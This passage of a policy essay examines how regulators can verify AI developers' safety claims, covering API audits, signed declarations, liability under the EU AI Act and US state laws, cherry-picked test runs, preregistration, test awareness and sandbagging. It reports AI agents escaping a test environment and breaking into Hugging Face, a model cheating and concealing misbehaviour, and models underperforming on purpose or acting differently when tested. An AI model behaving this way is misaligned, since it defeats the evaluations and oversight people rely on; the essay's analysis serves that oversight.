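A regulator that relied on a hash of the weights would miss the weaker classifier and flag the new file format. The same model can also differ between the companies that serve it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter that OpenAI's own interface lacks. Of the seven hosting companies they examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it ran each model.

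### Testing a model through its interface

Researchers have tried to identify models from their answers alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a statistical test, in which the auditor starts from the hypothesis that the answers come from the advertised model and looks for evidence against it. The usual worry is that a hosting company is secretly using a cheaper model, but a regulator could use the same methods on a developer.

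An auditor checking which model a company is running has to send questions that look ordinary. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest company could recognize strange test questions and send only those to the real model. The paper offers a test for open-weight models and reports that it can detect when a 4-bit version has been substituted for the original.

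Honest companies also serve the same model in different ways, which makes a test harder to calibrate. They choose different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the answers are), penalize repetition or add system prompts, often without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026), from a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model's weights and uses it to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. For an answer of L tokens (words or pieces of words), the score is

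z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The auditor finds the single temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero on average, which absorbs most honest differences. Then the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one answer in 740 would do so. The alarm threshold comes from running the advertised model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the most forgiving result.

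Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers then simulated companies that answered a random 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of these companies in 13 of 16 settings, for under $0.16 in interface charges per audit. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model family, it caught none, even with 400 requests. The rank-based test also caught none of the main substitutes once the researchers adapted it to allow for the same variation among honest services, so its earlier success depended partly on a narrower definition of an honest service.

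This weakness is a problem for regulators, because a developer that swapped models would probably use a closely related one, such as a later checkpoint. But it would probably switch all of its traffic, which should be easier to detect than switching 10%. The 26 services also don't include ten others that ran the model at about 4-bit precision, added their own system prompt or ignored the auditor's temperature setting. *API-TAIL* analyzed those separately, whereas the rank-based paper counted a 4-bit version as a substitute. Statistics can't determine which approach is right, so the law has to define how much compression makes a different model.

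An auditor without access to a closed model's weights can record the model's behavior during the official test and check for changes later. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities that some interfaces return alongside each token. Its method can detect a single step of further training from requests with one token of input and one of output, but only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses only the text. Its method searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens, because a tiny change to the model can then change which token it produces. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

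Such sensitive methods would flag many harmless maintenance changes. They also show only that something changed, not whether the model became more dangerous. Outside researchers may not be free to use them either. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

A regulator could make the alarms useful by requiring a signed list of the system's parts, with a separate hash for the weights, the system prompt, each classifier and the precision settings. The developer would submit the list with its test results and add an entry to an append-only log whenever a part changed. If the interface then behaved differently and the log had no new entry, the regulator could ask the developer why. Abraham and Bucknall propose something similar, in which the developer must disclose a changed component within a fixed period, but only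 a substantial shift in abilities or refusals requires a full new evaluation. That division is sensible because a developer that discovers a new way around its safeguards should be able to fix the classifier the same day and report the change afterwards.

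## Making the developer vouch for its own information

A regulator with an authentic log still has to decide whether to believe it. The method of verification that takes the fewest regulatory resources is to make someone at the developer do it. A named person compares the submission with the underlying records and signs a declaration that it is correct, and the law imposes a penalty if it is not. The regulator does not need a laboratory or access to the model, but it relies on an employee of the company it supervises.

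A declaration is of little use unless it makes specific claims that an investigator could later test. "Accurate to the best of my knowledge" commits the signer to very little. In the biology example, a better declaration would state that the signer matched the checkpoint's hash to the one on the test server, re-marked forty transcripts by hand, and confirmed that the report lists every run since a given date.

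### What the signer promises

Laws hold the signer to different standards. The most lenient forbids only statements the signer knows are false. A stricter one requires the signer to have checked the statement with reasonable care. The strictest requires the statement to be correct and complete, whatever the signer knew or did.

| What happened in the biology test | Not knowingly false | Reasonably checked | Correct and complete |
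|---|---|---|---|
| The signer knew the model had solved 34 tasks and reported 28 | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A grading bug hid correct answers, and re-marking a few transcripts would have exposed it | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| A grading bug hid correct answers, and no reasonable check would have found it | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| The developer had run the test five times, and the signer reported one run without asking about others | No breach | Breach | Breach |

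Under the most lenient standard, an executive is safer not asking questions. The regulator also has to prove what the executive knew, which usually takes internal messages or a witness. The strictest standard avoids both problems, but it can punish an executive who was careful but unlucky, and developers might respond by volunteering less information.

A sensible law would use both stricter standards. The developer controls the records of which checkpoint it tested and how many times, so it should answer for any mistake about them. Nobody can guarantee that an estimate of how much a model would help a terrorist is correct, so the law should require only a reasonable basis for such judgments.

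### Banks, public companies, reactors and platforms

Section 165(6)(a) of the UK's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the regulator choose how a firm verifies its information, so the regulator could require a director's signed declaration. Under section 177, a firm that ignores the requirement without reasonable excuse can be punished for contempt of court, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly supplies materially false or misleading information commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Recklessness covers a director who suspects the figures are wrong and signs anyway, but not one who is only careless. The regulator can deal with some of that carelessness by specifying which checks the director must make, because a director who skips them has failed to comply even if the figures are right.

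The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that they have set up internal controls and recently evaluated them. An officer who knowingly certifies a non-compliant report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification is willful.

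The words "as far as they know" matter in court. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under this rule. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

In the United States, 10 CFR 50.9 requires the information that a nuclear licensee gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the records it must keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A licensee can breach this duty without knowing that the information is wrong, although the Commission considers intent when it decides on a sanction. The licensee must also report, within two working days, any information that it identifies as having significant implications for public safety. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not withhold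 four worse test runs because nobody had asked about them.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it harder for senior people to plead ignorance. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from an online platform, it can require the company to name a senior manager who can ensure that it complies. If the company then commits an offence by ignoring the demand or giving false answers, the named manager is also guilty if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. This regime would be the easiest of the four to copy for AI, because the company names the manager before it answers, which gives the manager a strong reason to check the information.

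### What the AI laws require

The EU AI Act comes closest to the nuclear rule. Under Article 91, the people authorized to represent a developer must supply the information the European Commission requests. Lawyers may answer for their clients, but the clients "remain fully responsible" if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines apply only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so a developer that made every reasonable check could give a wrong answer and not be fined.

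It is also unclear which information the fine covers. Article 101 penalizes a developer that failed to comply with an Article 91 request "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A developer could argue that the quoted words apply only to replies to a request, which would exclude the safety report it sends the Commission before release. The Commission can avoid this argument by formally requesting any result that matters.

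California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, bars a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless misstatement is therefore a violation, which places SB 53 at the "reasonably checked" standard.

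The ban covers misleading statements, so reporting only one run out of five would probably violate it. But developers need to publish only summaries of their risk assessments, and the statute has no general duty of completeness. It also defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A false statement about a smaller danger may fall outside the ban. Only large developers face the statute's penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

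Lawmakers had considered a tougher version of SB 53. To satisfy opponents, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

New York and Illinois word the ban and the exception almost the same way as California, but allow penalties of up to $3 million for each violation after the first. The final version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

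New York's amendment, usually described as a retreat, weakened the penalties but raised the standard of care. According to the National Law Review's summary, the earlier version banned false or misleading statements and omissions only if they were made "knowingly" and in documents that the developer produced under the Act. The final version also covers careless statements and is not limited to those documents, although it no longer mentions omissions explicitly.

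| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law penalizes | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Materially false or misleading statements on catastrophic risk or the developer's safety framework | As California | As California |
| What excuses an error | No intention or negligence | Good faith and reasonableness together | As California | As California |
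| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Must an officer certify that the information is true? | No | No | No | No |
| Can the regulator prescribe how the developer verifies it? | No express power | No express power | No express power | No express power |

None of the four laws gives a regulator the power, found in section 165, to tell a company how to verify the information it supplies. Article 91 does not include a method of verification among the things the Commission must put in a request. The Commission can partly make up for this by requesting the test logs and transcripts and checking the answer itself. It is less clear that it could require an executive to re-mark forty transcripts and sign for the result, because that would be new work for the developer.

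New York and Illinois let their agencies set the "form and the manner" of the disclosure statement, but in context "manner" refers only to how the developer files it. A developer that leaves false information in the statement uncorrected faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

New York has a better route because its new AI office can make rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*). The office could try to use this power to require a signed declaration with each risk summary, though a developer might challenge the rule as going beyond reporting. The Illinois Act has no comparable clause. It does require a personal signature on one safety document, the annual independent audit that starts in 2028, but the lead auditor must sign it, not anyone at the developer.

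### California's law in practice

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its safety framework. OpenAI had classified the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the framework requires special safeguards at that level in case a model deceives people or sabotages safety research.

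OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, according to indirect tests and the company's own experts. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, since an older and weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

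OpenAI's defense depends on which violation the state alleges. If the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about following its framework, the company can rely on the good-faith exception, and an honest, reasonable reading of unclear wording may be enough. But SB 53 separately penalizes a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and the exception does not cover that violation. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and it would be odd if OpenAI benefited from the ambiguity of a sentence it wrote.

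SB 53 was less useful after the most serious incident of the year, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside the statute's disclosure and enforcement rules. Most of the statute's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself and later asked California for a stronger law.

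The state sued OpenAI under older laws. The California Attorney General's Office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The suit followed on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second claim includes the allegation that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing. Neither is a direct claim for SB 53's penalties.

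One of the alleged falsehoods is the kind of statement a verification duty is meant to cover. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. Nobody outside the company could have checked that assurance when OpenAI gave it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the state's argument that the company's misrepresentations still hide the full extent of its violations.

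OpenAI's spokesman responded that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort since the incident, including publishing technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

### When does a lie pay?

Suppose a developer wants to hide a test result that would delay a release. If G is what it gains from the lie, p is the chance that a regulator detects and proves it, and F is the fine, a developer that cares only about money will lie if

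G > p × F

If the early release is worth 150 million, California's cap of 1 million alone can't deter this lie, because even a developer certain to be caught would lose less than 1% of its gain. Under the EU AI Act, a developer with a turnover of 20 billion faces a fine of up to 600 million. The maximum fine is four times the gain, so it deters the lie once the chance of detection exceeds 25%.

That figure assumes the maximum fine. The Commission has to consider the violation's gravity and duration and keep the fine proportionate. If it fined the developer 300 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50% for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. At 150 million, even certain detection would only cancel the gain.

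Turnover is also a poor measure of what some developers stand to gain. A young company with little revenue and a very high valuation might face only the €15 million alternative, yet it could gain more from a well-timed release than an established competitor that risks a fine forty times as large.

Repeat violations raise the total penalty slowly. At $1 million each, it would take 150 proven violations in California to match the $150 million gain. In New York and Illinois, where the first violation costs $1 million and each later one $3 million, it would take 51. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations, because one false system card could be a single violation or a separate one for every false statement in it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI raises the same question on a larger scale. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so a court would have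 to impose 60,000 such penalties to reach $150 million.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but a developer loses those profits only if the state proves its case. If the developer in the example had to give up the full 150 million and pay a 1 million fine when caught, lying would still be profitable on average unless the chance of detection were above 99%.

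The possible loss of a market matters more than the fine. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that does not comply risks a further fine. If a withdrawal cost the developer 900 million in sales on top of a 600 million fine, a 10% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. A developer also risks its reputation with customers, investors and staff, though this may matter less to one that expects to be first to a technology its customers can't do without.

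These calculations treat the developer as one person, but an employee has to sign. The company keeps most of the 150 million, while the employee might get a bonus. A modest risk of prison could easily outweigh that bonus, which is why financial regulators favor personal liability. None of the four AI laws imposes it, although a state can try to hold executives liable in other ways. For example, the Florida Attorney General's Office has filed a complaint under the state's consumer protection law asking a court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

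The calculation also covers only deliberate lies. A developer that honestly believes a bad test doesn't weigh up the fine at all.

### Employees who could expose a lie

Raising the chance of detection is often cheaper than raising the fine, and employees are the people most likely to know that a submission is false. Suppose ten people saw the hidden test result, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, which is just enough for the 600 million fine to deter the lie. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, the combined chance falls to about 10%, and the fine no longer deters the lie.

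Employees of the same company share managers and often own stock that would lose value if a lie came out, so they don't decide independently whether to go along with it. The chance that at least one of them objects is therefore probably lower than it would be if they did, but it still rises with the number of people who know. A rule that makes several people sign for parts of a submission can therefore help even if none of them is unusually brave. For example, the engineer who ran the biology test could sign for the number of runs and the head of testing for the list of results, so a lie would need both of them to cooperate.

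SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about any violation of the statute. The second ground matters most here because it lets an employee report a false statement without showing that anyone is in danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

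The rules of proof favor the employee. Someone who sues has to show that the report contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover employees without formal responsibility for incident risk, who may include an engineer who maintains the grading code and notices a false result. California's general whistleblower law still covers these employees. Developers also often hire outside specialists to write and run tests, but lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's protection, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

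The Illinois General Assembly adopted similar protections but left out California's special rules of proof. New York's final text has no whistleblower section, although the National Law Review described employee protections in the earlier version. Employees there have to rely on the state's general labor law. In the EU, the existing whistleblower directive covers people who report violations of the AI Act.

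None of the three state laws provides a reward for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Even if California did the same, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from a $1 million penalty, which may be less than a senior AI researcher would lose by leaving their job.

### What OpenAI assured METR about GPT-5

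METR, the nonprofit whose time-horizon estimates appeared earlier, used a kind of declaration when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It wanted to know whether the model could cause a catastrophe by greatly accelerating AI research, surviving and spreading outside human control, or sabotaging its developers' work. METR's tests could help answer this only if certain facts about the model's training were true. METR could not observe those facts, so it gave OpenAI a checklist and asked for assurances.

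METR read a number of GPT-5's reasoning traces, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem, for signs that it was deliberately doing badly or deceiving its testers. Clean traces are reassuring only if the developer has not trained the model to make them look clean. METR also needed to know that GPT-5 did not do more of its reasoning out of sight than earlier models, and that OpenAI had not seen it perform surprisingly well at something METR's own tasks would miss.

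METR had access to the model and its traces but not to the training records, so it had to take the assurances on trust. The assurances were also hard for OpenAI to verify, because a large company trains a model in many environments written by different teams, and the signer may not know that one of them rewarded tidy-looking traces. The signer might honestly answer "no" only because the people they asked had not heard of any such environment. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report, which further limited METR's independence.

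The checklist was still a good idea because short answers to precise questions let OpenAI vouch for facts about its training without revealing trade secrets, and let METR tell readers which of its conclusions depended on OpenAI's word. METR would have depended on OpenAI just as much after a vaguer exchange, but the dependence would have been harder to see.

In 2025, developers faced no legal penalty if the assurances were wrong. SB 53 may now impose a small one, because its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to statements made to the public or the state. The European Commission could go further by asking a developer METR's questions under Article 91, where a careless wrong answer could bring a fine of up to 3% of the company's turnover.

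## How a true and authentic record can still mislead

A regulator can get the wrong idea of a model even when the head of testing has matched the checkpoint's hash, re-marked the transcripts by hand and signed an entirely true declaration. This happens when the developer has other results that it did not send, or when the test does not measure the danger. A signature can't reveal either problem, because nobody has altered the record.

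### The lowest of ten runs

Suppose the model in the biology example has a true success rate of 18% on the 200 tasks, so the developer's 15% limit should block its release. A single run will rarely give exactly 18%, because the model's answers vary from run to run. If the model has the same 18% chance on every task and the attempts are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of how far a score typically lands from the average) is

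√(0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7 percentage points. The lowest of ten draws from a bell-shaped distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the middle, which here is about 13.8%. A developer that runs the test ten times and sends only the lowest result can therefore expect to report about 28 solved tasks, just under the limit.

| Number of runs | Expected lowest score | Chance that at least one run is below 15% |
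|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 11% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 45% |
| 10 | 13.8% | 70% |
| 20 | 12.9% | 91% |

Every figure in that report is true, and the log behind it is original.

The calculation somewhat overstates how much a developer can gain by picking its best run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) distinguishes between variation due to the choice of questions and variation in repeated answers to the same questions. Only the second kind helps a developer that reruns the same 200 tasks. If the model always solved the same 36 tasks and failed the rest, every run would give 18%, and the developer would have no better run to report.

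Real models fall somewhere in between. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve AI coding agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Each set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One set-up averaged 16.4%, but its lowest run was 14.4%, so a developer with a 15% limit could have reported that run as a pass.

That set-up's standard deviation was 1.2 points, while the formula above gives 1.7 for a test of 500 tasks. If the biology scores also varied less than the formula predicts, by the same proportion, the lowest of ten runs would average almost exactly 15%, and the developer would need about twenty runs to expect a lowest score of 14.3%. This is a small obstacle, because extra runs require only computing time.

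### Selective reporting on a public leaderboard

Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers do this with safety tests, because they never see the missing runs. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site's operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model.

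*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from about two million of these comparisons and found that some developers tested several private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in early 2025, before the company released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

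The researchers also submitted one checkpoint twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 private versions added about 50 points. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized.

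LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this, though not the 27 versions. LMArena says that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that the two scores for the same checkpoint were within the margin of error. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as visitors keep voting on the released model.

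LMArena has a fair point about the size of the effect, because a simulated gain depends heavily on how much the researchers assume the versions differ. But its point about the margin of error supports the critics, because a developer that picks the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

New votes eventually correct the bias, but a test of dangerous abilities doesn't keep collecting results after release, and the developer can stop testing as soon as it gets a favorable score. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in September 2025, still lets developers test several private versions, but it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Regulators could similarly require one more run after the developer has chosen its model, and count only that run. In the biology example, the extra run would have an 89% chance of reaching the limit and blocking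 release.

### Making every run visible

Preregistration means filing the plan for a test before running it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template in which researchers fix the exact model version, the full wording of the prompts, the number of retries, the scoring rule and how they will treat refused or garbled answers. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot runs.

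Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment to show why the pilot runs matter. The experiment tested whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates. Depending on the version, the models appeared strongly swayed, unaffected or pushed in the opposite direction. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar problem in safety testing, where the choice of scoring method alone could create or reverse a finding. It calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and according to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI publication venues do not require it.

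Other sciences have more experience with preregistration. Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies in psychology and related fields report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if researchers had less room to choose. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI evaluations, calls for a public, timestamped plan even earlier, before developers build the test.

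Preregistration works better against lucky runs than against weak test designs. If a developer secretly runs the biology test ten times and then registers an eleventh run, any luck in the first ten does not carry over to the eleventh. But the secret runs might reveal a prompt that makes the model do badly, and the developer could write that prompt into the plan. To catch this, the regulator needs to know about the model before the results exist and have enough expertise to see that the prompt is poor. It also needs to know that the registered run has not already taken place.

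In a numbered log, the test software gives each run the next number before the run starts, so even runs that later crash or that someone abandons have a number. If the developer also keeps the log append-only, as described earlier, a missing number shows that someone has removed a run.

The log must also allow honest corrections. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lowers a published web-search test score from 83.97% to 83.73% because the company found three more answers that the model had reached by an unintended route. A regulator should be able to see both figures and the reason for the change.

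A numbered log is complete only if every computer that can run the model records its runs there. A run on an unlogged server gets no number, so it leaves no gap in the sequence. The regulator must therefore know what computers the developer has. Undeclared computers cause the same problem for training records.

The third remedy is a duty to report every run, and EU food law offers a good model. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (European Parliament and Council, 2019) requires a company seeking approval for a product to notify the EU's food safety authority of each study it commissions or carries out to support the application. The notice gives the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned end dates. Laboratories in the EU must separately notify the authority of the same studies.

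If the company then leaves a notified study out of its application without a valid justification, the application is invalid. The company can resubmit with all the studies, but the authority waits six months before checking whether the new application is valid. For an AI developer racing a competitor, a six-month delay could hurt more than California's maximum fine of $1 million.

The laboratory's separate notice is the best part of the scheme, because a company needs the laboratory's help to hide a study. It would also be the hardest part to copy, since AI developers usually run their own tests. An outside contractor or a company that rents out computing power could sometimes send the second notice, but often there would be nobody to send it.

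The duty would also need careful wording. The food rule covers studies meant "to support an application", and under similar wording a developer could avoid reporting an embarrassing run by labeling it internal research. A duty to report every result would be too broad, because developers test checkpoints automatically throughout training and would send the regulator more results than it could review. A workable duty might require developers to report every run of a test that has a release limit attached, on any checkpoint they consider releasing, and only totals for everything else. The regulator would first have to know which tests have release limits, so the duty works best together with preregistration.

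### Does a ban on misleading statements already cover omission?

The state bans on misleading statements and the EU's fines for incomplete answers probably make a separate duty to report every run redundant in the most blatant cases. For example, a developer that writes "the model scores 14% on our test" after ten runs that averaged 18% has told a half-truth.

A developer that worded its report carefully would be harder to catch. It could choose one run and write "In the run on 3 March, the model solved 28 tasks" without claiming anything about the others. That sentence misleads only readers who assume there were no other runs, and Vaccaro notes that the norms for disclosing such choices are still underdeveloped in AI research. The state laws also require only summaries of risk assessments, and every summary leaves something out. A developer's defense would probably resemble LMArena's reply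 that the practice was public and its effect small.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a central anti-fraud rule in securities law covers half-truths but not pure silence. Investors could not use it against a company merely for leaving out information that another rule required it to disclose, although the securities regulator could still enforce that other rule. A state court need not read an AI statute the same way, but the final text of New York's statute no longer mentions omissions explicitly, and a developer would surely point this out.

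The EU's wording is broader because it penalizes "incomplete" information, but whether an answer is complete depends on the question. If the European Commission asks for every run since a given date, leaving out nine of them is a plain violation. But if it asks for "the result of the evaluation", the developer can argue that its answer was complete without them.

Even if a ban clearly covered omission, the regulator would still have to find the missing runs, prove that they mattered and, in the three states, overcome the good-faith exception. Under the food rule, the authority compares a list with an application and can reject the application for a mismatch alone. The ban is still useful as a backstop, because a false entry in a register or log would itself be a false statement, but it does not cover tests that the developer never ran.

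### When the test draws out too little

A developer can accurately report every run of a test that is too weak to show what a model can do. The weakness often lies in elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks when given a single attempt and 52.9% when given five. It solved only 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts, so it solved many tasks on some attempts but not others.

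Extra training can also reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in which training a model on a single correct example sometimes raised its score, even when the model had not been deliberately underperforming. A developer that skips this step may report a true score that understates what the model can do.

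### Models that recognize a test

Developers control elicitation, but they have less control over whether the model notices the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest release scored highest.

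These figures measure what models can do when asked, using questions the researchers chose to suit each model. They do not measure how often a suspicion of being tested arises unprompted or affects a model's behavior. Some of the measured skill may also reflect sensitivity to writing style, since every judge rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The researchers corrected for part of this effect.

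Models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% during training. But in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model showed significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always put it into words. A regulator therefore can't solve the problem just by discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test.

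Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence for such a change is thinner. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of being tested and repeated its behavioral tests. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while most other results changed little. The company's ordinary tests may therefore make the model look slightly safer than it is. Alternatively, suspicion of a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would be equally suspicious of real criminals.

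A drop in recorded misbehavior can mean that a model is safer or that it has learned to avoid detection. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that the model cheated, concealed misbehavior and reasoned about its test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these problems. It would worry more about hidden misbehavior if future models appeared to misbehave much less, and it argues that telling the two explanations apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

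### Models that underperform on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, would most undermine a limit such as 15%, because the model itself would keep the score down. Taylor and colleagues tested whether investigators could detect it. One team trained five models, two of which did worse on certain tests than they could, and gave the models odd habits to confuse the investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the two underperformers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

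The second team classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have averaged two or three. It missed one underperformer and wrongly labeled all three honest models as underperformers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found the underperformer it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

Training on one correct example restored the full ability of every underperforming model. But it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers routinely use such training to remove possible underperformance, whether or not anyone has detected it.

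The experiment probably makes detection look harder than it is today. People built these models to deceive the investigators, much as a malicious developer might, and the researchers think basic monitoring would probably catch current models that underperformed on their own. The experiment also involved few models and only one team of investigators. However, the more recent *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes in its review of the research that detectors based on a model's internal activity vary from model to model and generalize poorly across types of deception.

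### How an honest developer signs a wrong conclusion

Suppose a patient user with good tools could get the biology model to solve 60 of the 200 tasks, but it solves only 28 in the developer's test, because the prompts were poor or because the model detected the test and gave worse answers. The head of testing checks the hash, re-marks the transcripts, lists every run and signs a statement that the model solved 14% of the tasks and gives a beginner little help. The 14% figure is correct, but the claim about beginners is wrong, even though the signer believes it and has made every check that the law could reasonably expect.

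None of the penalties in the AI laws would apply to this signer. A duty to verify the result does not help much either, because repeating the test reduces random error but not the flaw that every run shares. An outside laboratory that repeats the test will also count about 28, and the average score over a hundred repetitions would fall within about half a point of 14%.

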